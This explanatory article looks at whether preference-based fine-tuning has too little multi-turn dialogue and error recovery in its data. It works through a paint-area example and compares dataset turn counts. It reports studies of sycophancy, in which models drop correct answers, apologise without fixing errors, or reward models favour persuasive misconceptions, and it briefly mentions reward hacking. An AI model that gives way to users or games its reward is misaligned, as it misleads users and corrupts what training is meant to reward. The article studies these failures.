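# Whether preference-based fine-tuning under-represents multi-turn dialogue and recovery from errors

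## The claim and the kind of training it concerns

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements, made by people or AI models, of which of two or more replies is better. Most chat assistants have gone through some version of it. One hypothesis holds that these judgements include too few long conversations and too few cases of a model correcting its own earlier mistake, and that models therefore handle both badly.

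Suppose a user wants to paint a room four metres by five, with walls two and a half metres high, and asks a chat model for the wall area. The model adds the two lengths, multiplies by the height and answers 22.5 square metres. That is the area of only two of the four walls, and the correct total is 45. This exchange is turn 1 (a turn is one user message and the model's reply to it). In turn 2 the user asks how much paint two coats will take if a litre covers ten square metres, and the model uses its 22.5 figure and answers 4.5 litres. In turn 3 the user adds that the paint comes in tins of two and a half litres at £30 each, and the model replies that two tins will be enough, for £60. Both answers follow correctly from the wrong area. In turn 4 the user asks for a shopping list.

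The model can still catch the mistake here because it reads the history (all the earlier messages in the conversation) before each reply. It could return to the wall area, say that the earlier figure covered only half the walls, and list four tins at £120. That would be a recovery, meaning a later reply that corrects the model's own earlier mistake. Or it could list two tins, a roller and some masking tape, all neatly formatted, and the user would run out of paint halfway through the job.

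### From text predictor to chat model

Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009.

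Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example replies, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. Preference-based fine-tuning usually follows. People can supply its data with less effort because, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the recipe. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example replies for the SFT stage and then ranked the model's own outputs, between four and nine replies to the same prompt at a time. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, and each pair makes one comparison: a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one. Rankings for 33,000 prompts went into training a reward model, which is a language model altered so that it reads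 a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. Its training minimises the pairwise ranking loss:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* is the reply the labeller preferred, and *y_l* is the one the labeller rejected. *r_θ(x, y)* is the score the reward model gives to reply *y* after prompt *x*, and *θ* is the model's adjustable parameters. *D* is the set of comparisons, and *E* is the average over them. *σ* is the logistic curve, *σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))*, which turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the labeller prefers *y_w*. *K* is the number of replies in a ranking, and the fraction in front divides by the number of pairs among those replies.

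For example, if the preferred reply scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the difference is 1, the probability is 0.73, and the pair adds about 0.31 to the loss. If the scores are reversed, the probability drops to 0.27 and the pair adds about 1.31. Training adjusts *θ* to make the second case rarer.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards replies that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT version. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In InstructGPT, each episode consisted of one prompt, one reply and one score. Lambert notes that this single-step form is still common, though one can also model several turns as a longer episode. In the painting job, single-step training would penalise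 a wrong wall area only through the score for that reply, without counting the two tins in turn 3.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected replies. Because DPO learns from the same sort of comparisons as RLHF, any gap in those comparisons matters for both.

The loss doesn't require *x* to be a single message. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of chat models, defines a comparison as two responses that share the same prompt and previous dialogue. So *x* could hold the whole painting conversation up to the request for a shopping list, with the four-tin list as *y_w* and the two-tin list as *y_l*. Training on enough pairs like that would encourage a model to go back and check. But such a pair exists only if someone collects a comparison at the end of a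 conversation that already contains a mistake, at least one candidate reply repairs it, and the labeller notices the repair and prefers that reply. The label "preferred" doesn't guarantee any of this. As Lambert stresses, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong, so if both candidates list two tins, the labeller would simply choose the tidier list.

According to Lambert, common practice is to mask the earlier turns from the loss, so that only the reply being judged counts. A comparison at turn 4 can therefore teach a model what to write after a wrong wall area, but it does not directly train the model to get the area right in the first place.

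### Other stages can fill the gap, or widen it

In 2022, preference comparisons were central to the training recipe. Lambert writes that RLHF is now "just one piece of post-training", which covers everything done to a model after pretraining. The main addition is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs its code against tests, and rewards it for being right, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

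This stage can produce self-correction that no labeller asked for. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained directly from a pretrained one, with no SFT, and rewarded only for correct answers and a required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its replies grew longer and started to include checks and changes of approach, although nobody had shown it examples of repair at this stage. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. These repairs happen inside a single reply, however, and catching a slip a few lines back may not be the same skill as reopening an answer the user has already relied on.

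The finished model, R1, received only a little preference training. Its last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the final 400, because longer exposure risked reward hacking (replies that score well without being good). Each of the 66,000 comparisons behind its reward model for helpfulness paired one user query with two candidate replies. R1's helpfulness data therefore match what the hypothesis predicts, but much of the model's habit of self-checking came from other parts of its training. Recipes from 2026 are even more complex. Several developers now train a set of specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then distil them into one; Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. A gap in one stage of such a process is weak evidence about the finished model unless we also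 know what the other stages supply.

Reinforcement learning on single-turn problems can also make a model worse at revising its answers. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined models trained this way and called them "effective solvers but poor revisers" because they tended to repeat an answer after being told it was wrong. If such a model fails to correct the two tins, its preference data may have contributed little to the failure.

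Some newer reinforcement learning trains models on whole conversations with a simulated user. The model must continue from its own earlier replies, including bad ones, which single-turn comparisons leave out. However, the reward model that scores the conversation may still come from preference data. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), training on the reward model's score alone first raised and then lowered results on MindEval, a separate test of quality, while the score kept rising, so the model learned to exploit the reward model even with its own replies in the history.

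### The hypothesis in four premises

Taken apart, the hypothesis makes four claims:

1. Few comparisons come from multi-turn conversations.
2. Of those that do, few show a model repairing a mistake.
3. Models do worse late in conversations and after their own mistakes.
4. The make-up of the preference data causes this weakness.

Different papers support different parts of these claims. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that open training recipes consist mainly of single-turn data, which does not match how people use the models. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, likewise finds that much of the early progress concentrated on isolated prompts, and it lists accumulating errors among the difficulties of longer exchanges.

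In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) makes the most direct case that training under-represents recovery from errors. He argues that human demonstrations and preferences favour polished, error-free replies and that AI-written training data inherit this bias, so the data rarely show anyone making a mistake and then fixing it. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) made a similar conjecture, that models fail to correct themselves immediately because their training text contains little or nothing that would teach them to.

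Both arguments cover more than preference data. Tsui's also covers SFT, and the conjecture in *Physics of Language Models* is about the whole training corpus. Even if they are right about the missing repairs, preference comparisons may not be the cause, since better SFT examples might have fixed the problem.

### Under-represented by what measure

"Too few" needs something to compare with, and at least three yardsticks are in play.

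The most natural standard for judging under-representation is a situation's share of real use. If, to use invented figures, half of all conversations with a chat model go past the first turn but only a tenth of the comparisons do, then the comparisons under-represent multi-turn dialogue. Graf and colleagues complain of a mismatch in this sense. The standard is easy to state but doubtful as a target, because a model can already cope with a very common situation and need hardly any training on it.

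One could look at the share of failures instead. If recovery came up in only 2% of conversations but accounted for a third of the serious errors, a dataset that matched real use perfectly would still under-represent it by this measure. But nobody has a clean count of failures, and figures from controlled tests do not convert into one. Tsui planted errors in models' replies and found that the models corrected them 64.5% less often, on average, than when the same errors appeared in the user's message. He warns that this number does not estimate how often models fail in deployment. For mistakes that models had made by themselves, he could establish only that they knew enough to catch at least 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

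For someone building a model, the most important measure is how much data it needs to learn the skill, which can be surprisingly little. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used SFT to train a pretrained model on 1,000 single-turn examples, then added 30 hand-made dialogues. The proportion of excellent replies in a test of ten conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. In preference tuning, Graf and colleagues saw improvement on their multi-turn test even when synthetic conversations made up less than 5% of the training mixture. For error recovery, Tsui used SFT on 5,306 examples to reduce the shortfall in one 8-billion-parameter model by 76%.

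Lambert is wary of the larger lesson people have drawn from *LIMA*. He argues that a few thousand samples can change a model's style a great deal without giving it harder abilities. It is not obvious whether the painting example tests style or a harder ability. Following the thread of a conversation may be mostly format, but noticing in turn 4 that turn 1 left out two walls takes some checking.

The yardsticks can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. If 3% of a million comparisons are multi-turn, multi-turn dialogue is probably severely under-represented relative to real use. But the data still contains 30,000 multi-turn conversations, three times the smallest set that helped in the experiments by Graf and colleagues.

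### How the premises come apart

A shortage of multi-turn examples in training data does not necessarily harm a model or mean that adding more would help. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) looks at models that call external tools, and cites two training sets in which multi-turn examples made up about 2.5% of 4,000 items (roughly 100) and about 1.1% of 63,000 (roughly 700). The study then fine-tuned one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on only single-turn data and another on only multi-turn data. The multi-turn copy did not improve on a multi-turn test, while the single-turn copy largely kept its multi-turn score and gained slightly on single-turn questions. This was a single run of a small model, and calling tools differs from chatting, so the result hardly settles the question for dialogue.

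A model can also learn little from a dataset that contains many conversations. *MUSIC* (2025) points out that in standard preference datasets for multi-turn reward models, the two conversations in a pair mostly differ only in the final turn, which makes it hard for a reward model to learn what makes a whole conversation good. A developer could double the number of such pairs and refute the claim that multi-turn data are scarce without fixing this weakness.

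The comparisons may also lack repairs without making the model perform worse. Tsui found that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, showed little or no shortfall in correcting errors planted in their own output. He attributes this partly to the error-and-correction sequences in their training.

The causal premise is the hardest to establish because it requires comparing two models that differ only in their training data. Counting conversations or testing finished models is not enough. *Physics of Language Models* asks whether training on mistakes followed by corrections gives better reasoning than training on the *same amount* of error-free text. Without that control, a gain might come from the extra training rather than the corrections.

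## What counts as recovering from an error

Researchers need to define a repair before they can count repairs in a dataset or test a model for them. The mistake in the painting job could be corrected at several points, and each correction would look different in the training data.

### Four kinds of recovery

The model can first recover within the reply that contains the error. It writes 22.5, notices the missing walls and corrects the figure to 45 before the reply ends, so the user never acts on the wrong figure.

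If the reply ends at 22.5, the model can still correct the error unprompted later, for instance when the user asks for the shopping list. That request doesn't point to the error, so the model has to find it in the conversation history.

The user might also object after turn 1 that 22.5 sounds low, and the model recalculates and gets 45. The objection helps by pointing to the faulty reply, but the model now has to work out whether the user is right.

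Sometimes a mistake stays hidden until new information exposes it. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, give the example of a user who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." The assistant takes this to mean a departure before six and proposes a flight on that basis, which the user turns down. The refusal shows that the assistant has misunderstood something. If the conversation has also covered dates, airports and prices, it doesn't show what. Recovery here means finding the wrong assumption and revising the answer. (If the user had simply changed their mind about the time, they would need a new answer, but the assistant would have no mistake of its own to correct.)

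Corrections after an objection are the easiest to find in preference data, because a search for phrases like "that's wrong" will turn up candidates. Finding unprompted corrections requires checking the assistant's earlier replies for mistakes and then seeing whether the preferred reply fixes any of them. Misread assumptions are even harder to find, because a transcript records what the assistant wrote, not how it interpreted the user.

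A model could correct itself within a single reply, so a count of multi-turn conversations would miss corrections that appear in single-turn comparisons. For training to reinforce such a correction, the reply containing it would have to be preferred, and it often won't be if Tsui is right that people favour error-free replies. When a reasoning model corrects itself in its chain of thought, the labeller may never see the correction.

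Without feedback, models don't seem to change their answers much. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), six models could submit answers to the same problem repeatedly. When they received no feedback, 94.2% of runs on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, ended with the model repeating its answer. Some of those answers may have been right, so this percentage is not the rate at which models missed their mistakes.

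### Apologies, silent fixes and fresh starts

If the user objects to the 22.5 and the model apologises but gives 22.5 again, it has not recovered from the error, because the user still has the wrong area. Apologies are a poor guide to whether the answer improves. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small open models on multiple-choice questions. One of them, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its replies with a concession, but it corrected only 33.7% of its wrong answers and gave up 19.7% of its right ones.

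A silent fix is harder to classify. The model lists four tins at £120 without mentioning that its earlier answer was two. The list is right, and a test that marks only the final answer would give full credit. But a user who bought two tins after turn 3 wouldn't know why the number had changed. It seems best to count this as a corrected answer and record separately whether the reply mentions the error.

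The model might instead work everything out again as though turn 1 had never happened. It may get 45 this time, or it may repeat the mistake or forget that the user wanted two coats. Morosini and colleagues object to restarting failed conversations because a restart discards what the assistant had understood correctly along with the misreading, and the same failure can happen again. Their method estimates how likely each earlier interpretation is to be wrong, then keeps it, checks it with the user or drops it. Across four domains, it needed 46–79% fewer extra turns to reach the right answer than the best alternative they tested.

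A model that appears to correct an error may also only be returning to its usual answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with eleven closed models about moral dilemmas. In some replays, the transcript contained the verdict that the model reached less often over repeated attempts. Nine of ten models then moved back towards their usual verdict, by 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points, almost regardless of the user's follow-up.

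### Giving up a right answer

Now suppose the model correctly gives the area as 45, the user writes "I don't think that's right", and the model apologises and changes its answer to 22.5. The transcript contains an objection, an apology and a new number, just as a real correction would, so a reader has to work out the area to tell them apart.

Giving way to a user's objection without checking it is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Training that rewards this can be mistaken for training in recovery. If every user objection in a dataset is correct, a model that always gives way will fit the data perfectly and won't learn from it to check objections.

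In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, factual and mathematical questions. They replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and then asked for a final answer. The assistants sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones, even when they had stated high confidence. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

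In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran the FlipFlop experiment on ten models, using seven classification tasks and five ways of challenging the model's answer. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17%. Every model changed wrong answers more readily than right ones. GPT-4, for example, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But 88.4% of GPT-4's initial answers were right, so it had far fewer errors to correct than right answers to spoil.

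Laban and colleagues suspected that challenges are rare in training data and mostly come from users who have caught a real mistake. They fine-tuned Mistral-7b, an open model, on synthetic conversations in which only half the challenges were justified. The best version lost 3.8 points of accuracy under challenge, compared with 9.5 for the original. Another version, trained on one task, almost stopped apologising but lost 17.3 points. Balanced examples can evidently help, though this doesn't establish that unbalanced ones caused the original model's loss of accuracy.

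Those models are long obsolete, and some current ones are much harder to sway. Huang and Zhang tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They compared each model's answer after a user's objection with its answer in an otherwise identical conversation without the objection. Claude Opus 5 didn't shift, even on dilemmas where its own verdicts varied. GPT-5 mini shifted by 38.1 points when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but by only 4.7 when the user expressed mild doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted more in response to doubt (21.7 points) than to the opposite opinion (13.1). Across ten of the models, the ranking under one kind of pressure was almost no help in predicting the ranking under the other.

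Moral dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so these shifts are not errors. Huang and Zhang also tested models on arithmetic problems. One model redid the calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any working.

A model may abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees, even if it has all the evidence it needs. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports tests in which models had sufficient evidence but a user insisted on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss. Of the 468 cases that gpt-oss had answered correctly without the false claim, it lost 67 when the claim was added. It adopted the user's answer in 19 of those, declined to answer in 34, and gave other wrong answers in most of the rest. A test that measures only agreement with the user would miss most of these losses.

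### How preference data could teach it

People and reward models sometimes favour replies that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic preference dataset on 23 features, then estimated which features made people prefer a reply. Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest, although people also tended to prefer truthful replies. Sharma and colleagues also tested Claude 2's reward model on 266 popular misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower almost half the time.

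Models can learn to abandon correct answers when challenged before they reach preference tuning. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open checkpoints, or versions of a model saved at different stages of training. Pretrained models mostly kept a right answer when challenged only with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Models that had gone through SFT or later stages gave it up more often, at every level of certainty. In the Tülu 3 family, the problem was worst after SFT, and DPO reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at every stage, including DPO.

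Preference data can make a model abandon correct answers without containing obvious examples of that behavior, as the newer OLMo 3 shows. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 1,000 questions it had answered correctly, using 11 different wordings. The model abandoned 12% of its correct answers after SFT and 32% after DPO. When the researchers searched the DPO data for users correcting a fact, they found only 11 comparisons, and in those both replies did what the user asked.

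The cause seems to be which models wrote the replies. In half the comparisons, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred reply and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected reply. The large model gave way 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. A model trained only on these pairs abandoned 35% of its right answers. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that the tiny model's replies were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. This is evidence both for and against the hypothesis about missing repairs. Preference data did damage a multi-turn skill, but counting the objections and repairs in that data would not have predicted the damage.

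### Measuring both directions

The 0.6% is hard to interpret by itself. Blank and colleagues used only questions that the models had answered correctly, so the result could reflect either good judgement or stubbornness. Laban and colleagues point out that a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on their test, and it would also never recover from an error after an objection. A fair test needs to measure both how often the model corrects its wrong answers and how often it keeps its right ones.

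Lee measures both, counting the right answers that a model abandons instead of those it keeps. If *a* is the share of answers that are right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons, then the change in accuracy after a challenge is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

A challenge raises accuracy only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). Qwen3-4B started with 66% of its answers right (*a*), corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers (*c*) and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones (*k*). It gained 0.34 × 43.2, or 14.7 points, and lost 0.66 × 13.6, or 9.0, for a net gain of 5.7. With the same two rates, it would have lost accuracy on easier questions if it had started with more than about 76% right. The net change can't replace the separate rates because it depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as on the model's judgement.

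Lee's results also depended on how much the model could write before giving a final answer. The limits below are in tokens. MMLU is a set of exam-style questions, and ARC is a set of science questions.

| Model and questions | Reply limit | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 |
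| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 36.8% | 12.8% | −1.2 |

The losses for Qwen3-4B and OLMo-2 7B are too small to distinguish from chance. The jump in corrections is larger, and it changes how some of the earlier evidence should be read. Yao and colleagues read only the first letter of each answer, and Blank and colleagues told their models to give only the answer. Tests like these would miss most of a model's ability to correct itself. Their figures for abandoned answers may well hold up, though, since longer replies changed that rate much less in Lee's tests.

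Other small models often abandon right answers and seldom correct wrong ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that a Qwen model and a Llama model switched from right to wrong in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, and from wrong to right in only 12.5% and 14.0%. The two rates are not directly comparable, because there are several wrong answers to switch to but only one right one. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) puts replies that withdraw an answer without offering another in a separate category, because the model has given up its answer but has not adopted a wrong one.

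Lee also adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activations while it processed the challenge, to try to stop it from giving in. When the model answered immediately, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Its accuracy didn't change.

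## How much preference data has more than one turn

The first premise, that few comparisons come from multi-turn conversations, can hold for one developer but not another. Meta's comparisons for its 2023 chat models came from dialogues averaging 3.9 turns. In an open training recipe from 2025, by contrast, fewer than 4% of the preference-tuning prompts are labeled multi-turn.

Most of the useful counts come from five papers. *Llama 2* compares Meta's data with seven public datasets, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives averages by subject for Meta's next generation of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources of prompts for a family of models whose training data are all public. The other two papers describe open collections of human judgements. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set that NVIDIA paid annotators to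 produce, and *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) analyses votes from a free website where users compare two anonymous models.

| Preference data | Comparisons | Turns | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, for Llama 2 | 1,418,091 | 3.9 per dialogue | *Llama 2* |
| Anthropic Helpful | 122,387 | 3.0 per dialogue | *Llama 2* |
| Anthropic Harmless | 43,966 | 3.0 per dialogue | *Llama 2* |
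| Five other public sets | 1,336,459 | 1.0 per dialogue | *Llama 2* |
| Meta, for Llama 3 | – | 3.8 per dialogue | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Chatbot Arena, to January 2024 | 243,329 | 1.3 per sample | Chiang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 2.8 in the context | Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 3.5 in the context | Wang and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO stage | 259,922 | 3.8% labelled multi-turn | Ettinger and colleagues |

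The five single-turn sets are weaker evidence of under-representation than they seem. More than three quarters of their comparisons come from StackExchange, a collection of answers from question-and-answer forums, and another of the five sets consists of summaries. Neither set records conversations, so neither has a second turn. They are relevant here only because developers have mixed them into the training data for chat models.

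### Two averages from one table

*Llama 2* reports an average of only 1.6 turns for all eight datasets combined, although nearly half the comparisons are Meta's. A long dialogue can produce several comparisons, so an average over dialogues differs from an average over comparisons.

If each turn yields one comparison, a set's number of dialogues is its number of comparisons divided by its average number of turns. Meta's 1,418,091 comparisons would then come from about 364,000 dialogues, and Anthropic's 166,353 from about 55,000. The other five sets have one comparison per dialogue, for 1,336,459 of each. In total, about 2.92 million comparisons would come from 1.76 million dialogues, or 1.7 turns per dialogue, close to the published 1.6.

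If we average over comparisons instead, a four-turn dialogue counts four times and the result is 2.5. With *n_i* for the number of comparisons in set *i* and *t_i* for its average number of turns, the two averages are

$$\bar t_{\text{dialogues}} = \frac{\sum_i n_i}{\sum_i n_i/t_i} \approx 1.7 \qquad\qquad \bar t_{\text{comparisons}} = \frac{\sum_i n_i\,t_i}{\sum_i n_i} \approx 2.5$$

The overall figure for Llama 3 seems to be of the second kind. Weighting its four subject averages by their shares of the comparisons gives the published 3.8, whereas the first formula would give 3.5. Anyone who sets the 1.6 from one paper beside the 3.8 from the other is therefore comparing two different quantities, and part of the apparent growth between 2023 and 2024 comes from the arithmetic. (Most of the rest comes from the forum data, since Meta's own average barely moved.)

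Under the same assumption, each dialogue contributes exactly one comparison at its opening turn, so 1.76 million of the 2.92 million comparisons, or 60%, have no earlier messages. Neither average shows this share. A dataset can average 2.5 turns even when most of its comparisons are single-turn.

### Splitting a dialogue by turn

The assumption that each turn yields a comparison matches how Meta describes its later work. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, annotators held multi-turn dialogues with the models and compared replies at every turn. Meta then split each dialogue into one example per turn.

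If the painting conversation had gone through this process, it would have produced four comparisons. The first would concern the wall area and have no history. The second and third would cover the litres and the tins, and only the fourth would ask for a shopping list after three earlier exchanges. A collection made entirely of four-turn dialogues would have a quarter of its comparisons at each position. Since real dialogues vary in length, later positions are rarer. If *T* is the number of turns in a dialogue, the share of comparisons at turn *k* is

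$$\text{share}(k) = \frac{P(T \ge k)}{E[T]}$$

Here *P(T ≥ k)* is the proportion of dialogues that reach turn *k*, and *E[T]* is the average length. Every dialogue reaches turn 1, so the share at turn 1 is one divided by the average length. For Meta's Llama 2 data, that is 1/3.9, or about 26%. Fewer dialogues reach each later turn, so no later turn can have a larger share than turn 1, however long some of the dialogues are.

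Meta's token counts suggest that the Llama 2 comparisons were also spread over the whole dialogue. The average user message had 31.4 tokens and the average reply 234.1, so a turn averaged about 266. The average example, meaning one reply with everything before it, had 798.5 tokens, or about 3.0 turns. If annotators had judged only the last reply in each dialogue, the figure should have been nearer 3.9. This estimate is rough because it assumes earlier turns were as long as the last one, but the same calculation correctly gives 1.0 for each of the five single-turn sets.

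*Llama 2* reports 3.0 turns per dialogue in Anthropic's data, while Chiang and colleagues report 2.3 per sample. The token counts imply an average of about 2.4 turns per comparison. The two reported figures probably differ because one paper measured whole dialogues and the other measured each transcript up to the reply being judged.

Wang and colleagues asked annotators to judge only the last reply in each HelpSteer3-Preference conversation, so each conversation supplied one comparison. The reported 3.5 is the average length of the context that annotators read before judging, so it should be compared with Meta's 3.0 rather than its 3.9. The unit is also uncertain. If a "context turn" is a single message, a context that starts and ends with the user would average (3.5 + 1)/2, or 2.25, turns in the sense used here, and HelpSteer2-Preference would average 1.9.

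### What a mean leaves out

Two collections of ten conversations can have the same average length but differ in how many late turns they contain. For example, every conversation in one might have four turns, while in the other nine have two turns and one has 22. Both average four turns and give 40 comparisons when split by turn. But the first has no comparisons beyond turn 4, while the second has 18, all from one conversation about one subject. Training on the second collection would expose a model to long histories, but with little variety.

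Context length in HelpSteer3-Preference has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 4.1. Since no context can be shorter than one message, a spread that wide requires many short conversations and a few very long ones. The multilingual part is the most uneven, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 5.1.

Technical limits also kept very long conversations from appearing whole in either collection. Wang and colleagues capped contexts at 2,000 words. Llama 2's context window held at most 4,096 tokens, or about 15 turns of average length in Meta's data. The means of 3.5 and 3.9 are therefore good evidence that the data contain follow-up questions, but poor evidence that the data prepare a model for the 20th turn of a conversation.

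The averages also conceal differences between subjects. In the Llama 3 preference data, general English conversations make up 82% of the comparisons and largely determine the overall figure:

| Llama 3 preference data | Share of comparisons | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 4.1 |
| Coding | 6.93% | 3.2 |
| Multilingual | 5.19% | 1.8 |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 1.6 |

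Calculating the wall area in the painting example is a small reasoning problem, and Meta's dialogues were shortest for reasoning. Reasoning is also where a mistake at turn 1 can most clearly spoil the answer at turn 4. A dataset can therefore have plenty of multi-turn conversations but very few in which an early mistake affects later answers. In HelpSteer3-Preference, however, science and coding contexts are slightly longer than general ones (3.6 and 3.7 against 3.2), and multilingual contexts are the longest.

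### Comparison with real use

Chatbot Arena provides one measure of how long real conversations are. Its 90,051 users typed whatever they liked, and their conversations averaged 1.3 turns. Since every conversation has at least one turn, at most about a third can have gone beyond the first. By this measure, Meta's dialogues were about three times as long as real ones, and its data over-represented multi-turn conversation.

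But the website encourages short conversations. Users vote for the better of two replies and may continue if they can't decide after the first turn, so they have no reason to go on when one reply is obviously better. Many visitors presumably also came to test models rather than to get a job done. The figure of 1.3 is probably well below the average for ordinary use.

HelpSteer3-Preference gives an indirect view of more ordinary conversations. Wang and colleagues took its general and science prompts from WildChat-1M, a log of about a million conversations that ends in April 2024. The contexts average 3.2 turns for general subjects and 3.6 for science if each message counts separately, or 2.1 and 2.3 if only the user's messages count. These are not averages for WildChat as a whole, because Wang and colleagues balanced the selection by topic and complexity, and their word limit removed the longest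 histories. They do suggest that conversations of two or three turns are not unusual.

Graf and colleagues read multi-turn conversations from the Allen Institute's public chat site when designing their test, and found that users often explore related topics over several turns. This kind of reading can't establish what fraction of conversations are multi-turn.

The comparison with Olmo 3 doesn't require an exact figure. Chatbot Arena conversations average 1.3 turns. If only 3.8% of them had gone past the first turn, those would have needed to average about nine turns each, which seems unlikely on a site where people stop once they have chosen a winner. Olmo 3's labelled share therefore looks too small even compared with Chatbot Arena, which probably understates multi-turn use.

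### Open recipes

The 3.8% comes from two sources of 5,000 prompts each in the data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version built for ordinary chat. In one, a language model writes the user's follow-up requests, and the other adds invented earlier turns before an existing prompt. Ettinger and colleagues added both sources because real use often requires several turns, so the developers had noticed the shortage.

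The share labelled multi-turn, 3.8%, is a lower limit, because some of the 30,248 prompts from WildChat, another source in the same mixture, could also be multi-turn. If all of them were, the share would rise to about 15%. The true figure is probably much closer to 3.8%, since Graf and colleagues describe the Olmo 3 preference data as single-turn apart from the multi-turn additions.

Supervised fine-tuning does little to make up for the shortage of multi-turn preference data. The SFT mixture for Olmo 3 Instruct has 2,152,112 prompts and no source dedicated to multi-turn conversation. Graf and colleagues call the mixture "primarily single-turn". WildChat supplies 302,406 of the prompts, or 14%, and some of its conversations have several turns. Because both stages use mostly single-turn data, it is harder to blame the preference stage alone for any weakness in the finished model.

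UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset in which GPT-4 judges the replies, provides 22,303 prompts for the same DPO mixture. Graf and colleagues' description of the mixture is therefore indirect evidence that UltraFeedback is mainly single-turn.

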